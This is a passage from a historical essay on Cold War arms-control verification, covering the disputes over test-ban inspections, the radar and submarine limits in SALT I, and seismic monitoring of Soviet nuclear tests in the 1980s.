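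The American and Soviet scientists could not agree on a rule for deciding which events inspectors might visit. The Americans calculated that the Soviet rule would have classified the Blanca and Logan nuclear tests as earthquakes, which would have ruled out inspections. Fedorov replied that the American rule would leave most earthquakes under suspicion, and the Americans did not dispute this. "What kind of scientists are we," Fedorov asked, "if we cannot find a solution for such a problem?" Frank Press, an American seismologist, had told the meeting that scientists with the same data should reach similar conclusions, and he blamed poor communication for the disagreement. The Americans wanted small informal sessions, but the Soviets did not agree to them until the last week.

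The meeting ended with an agreed list of possible improvements to the system and three separate statements on everything else. Barth describes the American and Soviet scientists as splitting along national lines over instruments, theories and data. That is broadly right, but the British sided with the Americans on most points but not on magnitudes or the number of earthquakes. This suggests that the Americans' weakest claim was open to argument. Fedorov's closing statement attacked the Americans' scientific integrity. Eisenhower then called the Soviet statement "intemperate and technically unsupportable" and announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it did not do so.

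The earlier group had an easier job. It filled a gap in the 1958 report, so the Soviet scientists could agree to its findings without taking back anything they had signed. The second group had to decide whether the report was wrong, and deciding that it was would have given the West grounds to ask for more foreigners on Soviet territory. Better preparation might have prevented some of the quarrels, such as the one over the translation, but it would not have changed what the Soviet government stood to lose by agreeing.

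### A quota of inspections

The diplomats already had another way to handle uncertain data. Under a Western proposal of December 1958, inspectors would have visited every unidentified event equivalent to five kilotons or more, plus a fifth of the smaller ones. By the Berkner panel's figures, that meant more than 1,500 inspections a year worldwide. The Soviets wanted a veto over every visit. Early in 1959 Fedorov privately told the British delegate, David Ormsby-Gore, that Moscow would find inspections easier to accept if it knew how many to expect, and mentioned numbers from about three to more than twenty. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan took the idea to Moscow, and that April Khrushchev adopted it, arguing that the mere possibility of a visit would deter a cheater.

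A quota removed the need to agree on how many suspicious events there were, but somebody still had to choose the number. John McCone, who now headed the Atomic Energy Commission, said this was a technical question for technically qualified people to answer, while the State Department said it was political. In February 1960 the United States proposed to leave small underground explosions out of the ban temporarily and to make about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. That July the Soviets offered three, the figure their officials had been mentioning informally for a year. By 1961 Washington was asking for 12 to 20. Then the Soviet Union resumed testing, and in November it offered a four-paragraph treaty that, TIME reported, had no provision for inspection.

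### The remarks of 1962

The United States improved its seismic research, and by August 1962 it was ready to accept fewer than 12 inspections. In September, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in London at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on disarmament. Three American and three Soviet scientists there proposed sealed automatic seismographs, soon known as "black boxes," and wrote that a system using them would need "very few on-site inspections." None of the three Americans was a seismologist. Some American scientists at the conference also suggested in private that the West would be satisfied with very few inspections.

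In late October, about the time of the Cuban missile crisis, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, talked privately in Washington with Fedorov, whom he knew from Pugwash. Wiesner said he was confident that the United States could lower the number of inspections it was asking for if the Soviet Union again accepted a small number. On October 30 and November 7, Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, met the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in New York. Dean said afterward that the only figure he had mentioned was eight to ten inspections.

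Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on December 19 that he would accept two or three inspections a year, and that Dean had told Kuznetsov two to four would be enough. Kennedy was delighted that Khrushchev had accepted inspections again, but replied that Dean had said no such thing. Khrushchev later told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, that he had persuaded the Soviet Council of Ministers to offer three because he understood the Americans would settle for that number. When they asked for more, he felt betrayed. He said he could not go back to the Council for another concession, because opponents at home and in China would say the West would just raise its demands again.

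It is hard to say who had the facts right. Jacobson and Stein accept that Dean never offered two to four inspections and that Wiesner did not mean to suggest three or four. They had interviewed both men, who had strong reasons to remember it that way, but Khrushchev had just as much reason to blame the Americans. Soviet delegates later complained that an American official had denied the story only by saying that Dean had no authority to offer any figure other than eight to ten, which leaves open whether he offered a lower one anyway.

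Wiesner's remark would have been easy to misunderstand even if Fedorov passed it on word for word. The Soviets had offered three inspections a year in 1960. When the President's adviser suggested returning to that offer and promised an American concession in exchange, a Soviet official could reasonably conclude that three would be enough for an agreement. Wiesner was only trying to restart the talks, and he did, but nobody in Moscow could be sure whether he was speaking for the President or as a scientist to an old friend. The misunderstanding may explain why Khrushchev found it so hard to offer more than three, but not why the Soviets chose that number, since they had already offered it.

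### Three against seven

Official talks began in Washington in January 1963 and soon moved to New York. The two sides agreed that each country would run its own seismic stations and that black boxes would supplement them. They disagreed about how many black boxes to use and about inspections. The Americans wanted to settle first how large an area inspectors could search, who would be on the teams and what methods they could use. The Soviets wanted the Americans to accept the number of inspections first.

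James Goodby, an American official who worked on the treaty, recalled in an oral history published by ADST, which records the memories of American diplomats, that the official American figure was seven or eight inspections. He thought five might have been possible if the Soviets had allowed thorough inspections. Few of his colleagues believed the Senate would approve a treaty with only three. The Soviets refused to discuss how the inspections would work and ended the talks on January 31. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, gives the final positions as three for the Soviets and seven for the Americans.

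The difference between three and seven inspections had some practical value. The United States estimated in 1962 that the Soviet Union would have 50 to 75 unidentified events a year. If there were 60, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose at random, three visits would have a 5 percent chance of reaching the test and seven would have about 12 percent. If five of the 60 events were tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be about 23 percent with three visits and 47 percent with seven. Real inspectors would do better because they could concentrate on the most suspicious events.

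Studies during the 1958 tests had indicated that even at the right place, an inspection team would have a fairly small chance of finding radioactive debris from a hidden explosion. A few visits with wide freedom to search could therefore have been worth more than many restricted ones. The Americans had reasonable technical grounds for wanting to discuss procedures before the number of inspections, but to the Soviets this looked like another delay.

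More inspections would have done little to catch tests hidden in Latter's cavities. If a cavity weakens a signal so much that no station records it, inspectors have no suspicious event to visit. In 1959 many of the American scientists considered the cavities a more serious problem than the Nevada data and saw no effective remedy. In 1962 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, told senators that under the newest Western plan a cheater with a large cavity could test bombs well above ten kilotons without setting off the detection system. The administration was still offering to sign a treaty based on that plan.

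### The Moscow Treaty

Banning only atmospheric tests would avoid the dispute, and the idea was already years old. Senator Albert Gore had proposed it and Eisenhower had offered it in April 1959, but Khrushchev had turned it down because it would let the arms race continue underground. In August 1962 the United States and Britain put forward two draft treaties, a complete ban with inspections and a partial one without them. Goodby wrote most of the partial treaty with his colleague Thomas Pickering. The Soviets rejected both drafts at first, but in July 1963 Khrushchev signaled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests.

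American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and initialed a treaty ten days later. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It included no inspections or international monitoring posts, and each country would rely on its own detection systems. The treaty dealt with most of the fallout that had first made the public want a ban, but it allowed the weapons laboratories to keep working.

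Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and he won its support partly by promising that the United States would continue underground testing "vigorously and diligently." On September 13, while the Senate was still debating, the Atomic Energy Commission set off two bombs underground in Nevada. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on September 24.

### Who decides what is adequate

In Daley's summary of the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, technical evidence limits what a government can sensibly believe about a monitoring system, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. They can also exploit real uncertainty. Cavity decoupling was a real effect, but how much it mattered depended on assumptions about geology, digging and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban could choose the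 assumptions that favored the cheater and insist that any remaining risk was too much, while supporters could stress how hard the deception would be and what would happen if it failed.

Many of the scientists hoped that better data would largely settle the dispute. Berkner's panel asked for more than $52 million for seismic research over two years, and Press thought that careful joint study would bring the two sides together. There is good evidence for their view. The Soviet scientists accepted Latter's theory, and research under the Vela program reversed much of the bad news of 1959. The United States had expected 60 to 100 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above the size covered by its 1960 proposal, but by 1962 American scientists had cut the estimate to between 10 and 15. Washington's requests for inspections fell from about 20 to seven over the same period, and American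 officials would have found it much harder to lower them without the research.

But the better data did not produce agreement. The Soviet figure for inspections hardly depended on data, and it was three both when the Americans expected hundreds of suspicious events and when they expected a few dozen. Many of the American scientists at Technical Working Group II had come to agree with the Soviets that the number of inspections was essentially a political question. McCone wanted to leave it to technical experts, but he was hardly neutral. His commission developed the weapons, and treating the question as technical would have given its opinion more weight than the State Department's.

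The clearest evidence for Gallagher's argument is the treatment of tests in space. Technical Working Group I had found that a determined cheater might hide a test far from Earth by shielding the bomb. Teller called this a loophole big enough for "a herd of wild elephants." The United States nevertheless signed a ban on tests in space in 1963, before key parts of its monitoring system were working, though it would not accept a comparable doubt about detecting underground tests.

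Part of this difference had a technical reason, since sending a bomb and a shield into deep space would cost far more than digging a hole. Panofsky had similarly argued in 1960 that a cheater with unlimited motivation could always find a way, so governments had to ask whether anyone would go to the trouble. Answering that also meant judging the other side's intentions, which seismographs cannot measure. Scientists could tell Kennedy roughly what three or seven inspections would catch, but he also had to consider how much a few secret tests would help the Soviet Union, what the Senate would approve, and whether his own government was ready to stop testing. Wiesner later blamed political and military conservatism on both sides for the failure to ban underground tests.

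## The first strategic arms talks, 1969 to 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union continued to monitor each other with their own instruments, the principle that had settled the test-ban dispute in 1963. By the late 1960s these instruments included photographic satellites, which could count missile silos and submarines but could not show what was inside a missile. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and ended in Moscow on May 26, 1972, with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred both countries from building a nationwide defense against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze long-range missile launchers for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and let submarine launchers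 rise to 710 and 950 respectively.

Two groups negotiated these limits. Gerard Smith, who ran the American arms control agency, and Vladimir Semenov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, led delegations that met for months at a time and included scientists and military officers. From January 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, also negotiated in private with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) describes how the White House began these private talks without telling senior American officials.

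### Measuring a radar

A missile defense needs radars to find incoming warheads and guide interceptors to them. Interceptors are easy to limit by number, and the ABM Treaty allowed 100 at each permitted site. Limiting only the number of radars would have achieved little, because one giant radar can do the work of many small ones. Both countries also used large radars for early warning and satellite tracking. In July 1970, according to FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty*, the American delegation warned that Soviet early-warning radars had "a significant ABM potential" because they could track warheads at great distances. Large radars took years to build, but interceptors could be made in a factory and stored, so a country that already had the radars could build a national defense fairly quickly.

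Paul Nitze and Aleksandr Shchukin did much of the work on this problem. Nitze, the Pentagon's representative, was a former banker who had spent two decades on defense policy. According to a biography from Cornell University Press, he supported missile defense and also liked it as a bargaining chip. Shchukin was the scientist of the two, a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who specialized in radio waves. The treaty papers do not record who proposed what, so the credit given to the two men relies on participants' memories.

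The measure used in the treaty papers was a radar's "potential," its average emitted power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square meters. When a radar has to search a given patch of sky in a given time, it spreads its power over the patch, and the energy that reaches a warhead falls with the square of the distance. The warhead scatters some of that energy in all directions, and the part that gets back to the radar falls with the square of the distance again. The antenna catches an amount proportional to its area. So the strength of the echo is proportional to power times area, divided by the fourth power of the distance.

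That result does not depend on wavelength, so the measure works for radars of different designs. It uses average power because a radar transmits in pulses, and the peak power of a pulse indicates little about the total energy. The other side could also estimate average power and antenna area from a distance, by intercepting the signals and measuring the antenna in satellite photographs. The measure works less well for a radar pointed at a target whose position is already known, since accurate tracking also depends on wavelength.

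The agreed statements to the treaty set the limit on radar potential at three million, calculated as antenna area in square meters multiplied by emitted power in watts. An antenna of 100 square meters emitting 30,000 watts would reach it exactly. A radar with sixteen times that potential could search the same patch of sky at twice the distance, but in a simple count each would be one radar. The treaty let each country defend one field of missile silos with two large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once, plus eighteen smaller ones. Only the Americans were building such a site, in North Dakota, and the limit came from the agreed value for the smaller of its two large radars.

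Neither country could deploy a phased-array radar above the limit anywhere else, except for purposes listed in the treaty papers, such as early warning, tracking objects in space and verification. These exceptions were the weak point, because a satellite photograph shows a radar's size but not its purpose. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which it said was for tracking satellites. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The limit had still given the Americans a clear basis for their complaint.

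### Soviet diplomats and Soviet weapons

Shchukin could do this work because, apparently unlike many of his diplomatic colleagues, he knew a great deal about his country's weapons. The journalist John Newhouse reported in 1973 that Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer in the delegation, took an American delegate aside and told him there was no need to discuss Soviet military matters in front of the Soviet civilians. Ogarkov thought such information was for the military alone.

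The story is secondhand, and Ogarkov may only have been protecting his own authority, but it fits other evidence. In May 1971, Dobrynin told Kissinger that Semenov could talk for five hours on any subject but "wouldn't know anything about the military thing," according to a transcript of their call in *Editorial Note*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Dobrynin had a motive for saying so, since he was trying to persuade Kissinger that nothing Semenov had said to the Americans counted as an offer. At the Moscow summit a year later, the negotiators still used American names for the older Soviet submarines.

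A delegation like this can agree to a clause without its leader understanding what the clause covers, and the officers who do understand can block an agreement without explaining why. The Americans had to describe Soviet forces in order to negotiate about them, so a Soviet diplomat might learn more about his country's missiles from Smith's team than from Ogarkov. Access to the facts depended on whom the Soviet military trusted, and it trusted at least one civilian, Shchukin.

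### What Smith did not know

Smith, the head of the American delegation, was just as badly informed about his own government's diplomacy. Early in May 1971, at a dinner and again on a boat trip near Vienna, Semenov proposed to him an ABM agreement together with a freeze on offensive missiles. Kissinger had secretly offered Dobrynin largely the same terms, but Smith had never heard of them and reported them to Washington as a new Soviet proposal. Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that he now had to draft a formal reply to Semenov without telling anyone in the government that he had made the offer himself.

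Kissinger told Smith the truth about the deal over breakfast on May 19, a day before the two governments announced it. According to Smith's note of the conversation, in the State Department records, he said he cared more about the product than the process and thought the product was good. The Soviets would stop building land-based missiles while the Americans gave up nothing they were planning, which Smith said would be "quite a trick." But he found the drafting loose and told Kissinger he could take no responsibility for it. Kissinger said it was too late for more changes and that only a "highly secretive process" could have produced the result.

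Soviet and American accounts differ on what the two sides had wanted until then. According to Nazarkin (2024), who writes from the Russian side, the United States mainly sought limits on missile defense, while the Soviet Union sought limits on offensive weapons. American records from 1971 show the reverse, with Moscow pressing for an agreement on defenses alone. Both may be right about different years, because the Johnson administration had pushed for limits on defenses in 1967, when the Soviets were not interested.

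### The submarine numbers

The deal of May 1971 left out submarine missiles. Smith and Raymond Garthoff, a senior adviser on his delegation, both later criticized Kissinger for the omission. They had reason to, since the number of Soviet submarine launchers quadrupled during the talks, according to FAS's *SALT 1*. By spring 1972 Kissinger was trying to bring submarines back in. He gave Dobrynin an estimate of what the Soviets could have, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then handed him a paper listing 62 submarines and 950 launchers. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger told the Soviets in Moscow that the figure of 62 had "originated with us." Briefing notes from his office, *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972), defended the number by predicting that the Soviets would have 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years without a freeze.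 The prediction may have been reasonable, but the notes were meant to sell the agreement.

The harder question was where to start counting. The Soviets could reach 950 launchers only by scrapping an old launcher for each new one above a starting figure, so a higher starting figure meant less scrapping. Moscow wanted to start at 48 modern submarines. In *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger (1972) told Smith on May 21 that the true number was 41 to 43 and that Congress would insist on some retirements. The two sides had also discussed starting at 740 launchers, but had not settled whether that included the launchers on two older kinds of submarine, which the Americans called the H-class (nuclear-powered) and the G-class (diesel). Together these carried about 100 old missiles.

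| Starting figure | Old launchers the Soviets would scrap to have 950 modern ones |
|---|---|
| 48 modern submarines with 16 launchers each (768) | 182 |
| 740, all on modern submarines | 210 |
| 740, including 30 on the H-class | 240 |
| 740, including 100 on the H- and G-classes | 310 |

On May 25, Kissinger argued about this in the Kremlin with Leonid Smirnov, who oversaw the Soviet weapons industry. Kissinger had three members of his own staff with him and nobody from the delegation. Smirnov said that Washington had accepted 48 modern submarines in March, not counting the old ones. Kissinger said he had always included the old ones in the 48. "Not with me," said Dobrynin, who had been at the March meeting. As with Arthur Dean's disputed remarks about inspections in 1962, the two sides had no agreed record of the private conversation to check.

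They settled the H-class that evening. In his memoirs Kissinger wrote that Smirnov "innocently" mentioned that he had always meant to count these submarines. According to notes taken at the time, Kissinger raised the point himself. He noticed that the Soviet draft's reference to "nuclear" submarine missiles, read strictly, would cover the H-class, and asked Smirnov, who said yes.

The 70 missiles on the G-class submarines remained to be settled. Kissinger telephoned Smith in Helsinki, and Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, replied that he did not feel "sufficiently clued in to Moscow exchanges" to give firm advice. He still correctly counted 60 old launchers on 20 boats and 10 modern ones on two test vessels. He suggested leaving the boats out if the Soviets put no modern missiles on them, which was close to Kissinger's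 own compromise. He then had second thoughts and cabled that the Soviets might be getting a "free ride." Kissinger answered sharply that these were short-range missiles on boats that had to surface to fire, and that they made up less than 3 percent of the Soviet force. He later attributed Smith's change of mind to frustration at being so far away while his own negotiation was being concluded.

Kissinger was right about the military value of the G-class, and the Soviets accepted his compromise the next day. Smith, who had heard about the exemption by telephone, was reasonably worried about how to explain it to Congress. The figures themselves were a larger problem. The total of 740 included launchers still under construction, and an American intelligence estimate on The Black Vault put the number operational that October at 516. The agreement also let the United States go from 41 submarines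 to 44, but Nixon had privately assured Brezhnev that he would not build the extra three.

### How big is a heavy missile?

The Interim Agreement, in the text reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, bars either side from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it does not define "heavy." The Soviets refused to agree on a definition, so the American delegation announced its own, which did not bind the Soviet Union. It covered any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service.

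The Americans tried to get the same protection by limiting the size of silos. Early in the summit, according to the State Department's notes, Brezhnev told Nixon that there should be "no significant increase of either silo or missile" and was willing to express that as a percentage. Nixon suggested about 15 percent. Brezhnev said the experts in Helsinki knew the finer points better than he did, and that he would have to consult his colleagues about the number. Two days later Kissinger was asking only for a limit on the dimensions of silos, and he told the Soviets he had not insisted on a limit on volume.

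The final understanding allowed silo dimensions to grow by 10 to 15 percent. A silo that is 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has about 52 percent more volume (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15) and can hold a much bigger missile. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its main light missile, the SS-11, with the SS-19, which carried several times the payload. American officials conceded that this broke no agreed rule. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, thought the United States had to use the later talks to correct its disadvantage in payload, according to a history from the OSD Historical Office.

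The back channel was only partly to blame, since the delegation had already asked for limits in cubic meters and failed to get them. The formula it agreed in Helsinki on May 23 had no number at all, and the 10 to 15 percent came from Kissinger's talks in Moscow. The Soviet military presumably knew what it was about to build, and American expertise would not have persuaded it to give up the missile for a clearer text. But a specialist in the room could have pointed out at once what 15 percent meant for volume, and that Brezhnev had just offered to limit the missile itself. It is unclear whether that offer would have survived Brezhnev's consultations.

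### Kissinger's case

Kissinger's best argument is that the delegations had talked for a year and a half without agreeing on what to negotiate about. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* he lists the private channel's later results, including the SALT compromise of May 1971, an agreement on access to Berlin and the Moscow summit. Delay also hurt the United States, because the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year and the Americans had no comparable program to trade. Kissinger asked Smith what the Americans were "giving up that we were going to do," and it is hard to think of much. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that leaders of the period used arms control as part of a broader effort to avoid war and manage the rivalry. A president who saw the talks that way could reasonably care more about an agreement than about 70 old missiles.

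He also denied that a deadline had rushed him, and wrote that he had used Brezhnev's deadline to put pressure on the Soviets. Moscow gave way on May 26, which supports his account. But the Americans were under pressure too. A week earlier, Kissinger (1972) had passed on to Smith a Soviet complaint that the American delegation was too slow, and pressed him to finish by May 24.

These arguments justify a private line to Moscow better than they justify keeping American specialists away from it. Kissinger did receive written expert advice. Ten days before the announcement of May 1971, *Harold Brown on SALT* (K. Wayne Smith, 1971) summarized for him the views of a physicist on the delegation, who preferred an agreement covering both offensive and defensive weapons and judged that the Soviets would probably accept two American missile-defense sites if pushed. Kissinger could have received such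 advice from anyone he trusted without a leak to the Soviets or the press. But an adviser who didn't know about the private talks couldn't correct a number used in them. The editors at the Office of the Historian find that the messages between Smith and Kissinger often show "miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding."

In *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, Sokov (2025) argues that short, high-level meetings allow little more than an exchange of formal statements, while delegations that meet every day for weeks can question each other and find out why the other side objects. The radar limit came out of work of that kind. Concern about negotiating without such delegations returned in 2026, when envoys without specialists led the American talks with Iran. Still, Semenov and Smith also met for weeks without breaking the deadlock over what to limit,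 because neither had the authority to do so.

Smith's note of that 1971 breakfast also records Kissinger saying he knew who would be blamed if anything went wrong. Senator Henry Jackson attacked the unequal numbers in 1972 and won a resolution calling for equal limits in any later treaty. Smith left the government at the start of 1973, and the White House replaced much of the senior staff at the agency he had run. General Royal Allison, who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the delegation, also lost his place, while Kissinger became secretary of state in September 1973.

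## Independent scientists and test monitoring in the 1980s

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on July 3, 1974, capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon first proposed 100. Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that Defense Secretary Schlesinger insisted on 150. Seismologists outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, so the choice probably had more to do with the American weapons program than with verification.

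The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments promised to respect it from 1976. Separate talks on banning all tests stopped in 1980. From 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, and in 1982 it refused to resume the talks, partly because of doubts about verification. Scientists outside government set out to show that the Soviets were probably not cheating and that instruments could monitor a ban.

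### The wrong formula

Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion by first working out its magnitude, usually from P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth. They then convert the magnitude into kilotons, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The United States had fitted its formula to its own tests in Nevada and to French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits P waves well, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there.

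The government kept its own formula secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote published ones for both sites. Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons:

- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

If the Soviets set off exactly 150 kilotons, the logarithm of the yield is 2.176, and the Semipalatinsk formula gives a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets a logarithm of (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or 2.67, which means a yield of about 467 kilotons, about three times that of the actual, legal test.

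American officials had reason to expect this. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. But the government didn't correct its estimates of Soviet tests until 1977, and then it subtracted only about 0.2 from the magnitude. In the example above, that still leaves an estimate of about 264 kilotons. A correction of 0.4 is needed to bring it back to 150.

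Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, complain that officials set the 0.2 figure "by bureaucratic fiat" when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. Van der Vink and Paine explain more charitably that an Air Force review panel chose a low figure because it would rather overestimate a Soviet test than miss a violation. That was a sensible precaution for an intelligence agency, but the government then used the inflated estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty.

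Evernden and Marsh checked the correction with surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and lose little energy to the hot rock below. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P-wave yields were three to four times the surface-wave yields. A correction of 0.45 at Semipalatinsk brought the two methods into agreement, as did a separate estimate from P-wave travel times. Even with the correction, the five largest Soviet tests since the limit took effect averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh acknowledged that these tests might have been somewhat over the limit, but thought local rock or small errors in the formula were a more likely explanation. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University put the seven largest tests of 1976 to 1982 at close to 150 kilotons, while those who alleged cheating claimed 260 to 800, according to *Nuclear Test Detection*, a University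 of Alaska article. Analysts at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which had no interest in promoting a test ban, also found no evidence of cheating.

Officials also misused the margin of error. Analysts gave seismic estimates an uncertainty of a "factor of two," meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, who led the American side in the official talks on testing limits, told senators in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. That was possible, but van der Vink and Paine put the chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less at under 1 in 40. A cheater could not know in advance whether a test would measure too high or too low. If the errors were independent, the chance that three such tests would all measure 150 or less was about 1 in 64,000.

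That reasoning covers only random error, which analysts could also reduce by combining methods. Three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. An incorrect adjustment for the rock at a test site shifts every estimate in the same direction, and the best remedy is to calibrate the site with explosions of known yield. The treaty required both countries to exchange such data, but only after ratification. The United States declined to ratify, so it did not receive the data it said it needed, though the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

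### Stations in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet nuclear testing on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined. Two months later the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a close adviser to Gorbachev, told a conference in Copenhagen that private donors should pay for a laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, adding, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it."

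At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed joint seismic stations around the Soviet and American test sites. Velikhov turned out to need permission and spent the weekend getting it. He and the NRDC's chairman signed an agreement on May 28. This account comes from *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), by three physicists who worked with or alongside Velikhov.

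American seismologists set up the first station six weeks later, on July 9. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that it was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site. There were soon three, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the equipment. The team first used portable seismometers, which took 100 readings a second, to measure background noise and choose sites. For the permanent stations, Soviet crews drilled holes 70 to 100 meters deep into granite to reduce noise from wind and the surface, and the Americans planned to record 250 readings a second. On July 21 the Karkaralinsk station picked up a magnitude 4.6 earthquake 626 kilometers away, with clear signals up to 30 cycles a second, the limit of the recorder's filter.

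Those high frequencies were the main scientific attraction. Waves from a distant earthquake lose their high frequencies on the way, so an explosion that is nearby, or whose waves travel well, can stand out at those frequencies. In September 1979 a Norwegian array had recorded a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test at about the same time. The earthquake dominated the record between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles a second, while the test was obvious between 3.2 and 5.2.

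No nuclear tests were taking place at the Soviet site when the stations opened, so the two teams set off chemical explosives on September 2 and 3, 1987, to calibrate for the local rock. Two 9-ton shots registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, while a 20-ton shot registered only 2.7 because it blew out of the ground. A station 255 kilometers away clearly recorded a shot of about ten tons, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at the same moment.

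These results showed that a few good stations near a known test site could detect very small explosions there, but not that a network could monitor the whole Soviet Union. A cheater would more likely choose a salt deposit far from any instrument and might muffle the blast in a cavity. In the late 1980s most specialists still thought that monitoring the whole country would require stations across it, along with rules for large industrial explosions.

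The American half of the project went more slowly. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring device the administration preferred. They declined, and did not get to Nevada until 1988. In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), NRDC estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million, most of it from private foundations, and offered to hand the project over to the government.

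On August 8, 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The House had never before adopted a binding halt. NRDC credited the Soviet concession on monitoring with winning over moderates such as Les Aspin. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the measure just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland that October.

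### The governments' own experiment

The administration wanted the Soviets to see CORRTEX, an electrical cable that engineers lower into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic methods. But an error of one meter in the distance between bomb and cable changes a 150-kiloton estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also works only if the other side announces the test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect a secret test.

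Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon job, wrote in 1988 that colleagues hoping to slow the movement toward a complete test ban regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues." CORRTEX was a tool for measuring legal tests, and work on it took time away from detecting illegal ones.

In 1988 the two governments agreed to try their methods of measuring yield on each other's nuclear tests, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada for a test on August 17. CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismographs gave 140. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation.'" The State Department insisted that the explosion had been legal, which it probably was, since the readings were within CORRTEX's margin of error, but the United States had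 denied the Soviet Union the same allowance for error.

American scientists measured a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk on September 14. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield from seismic waves at 113 kilotons. Published formulas based on Nevada rock would have put a test of that size at about 360 kilotons, or about 200 with the 1977 correction. Nobody could seriously defend such figures once the test had been measured with cables in the ground beside the bomb. The experiment confirmed that the difference between the sites was real, as the outside scientists had argued for years.

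In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that past evidence had suggested some tests were too large. The Senate approved the treaty that September, with CORRTEX among its new verification measures. By then Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would work about as well as CORRTEX.

### A warhead on a cruiser

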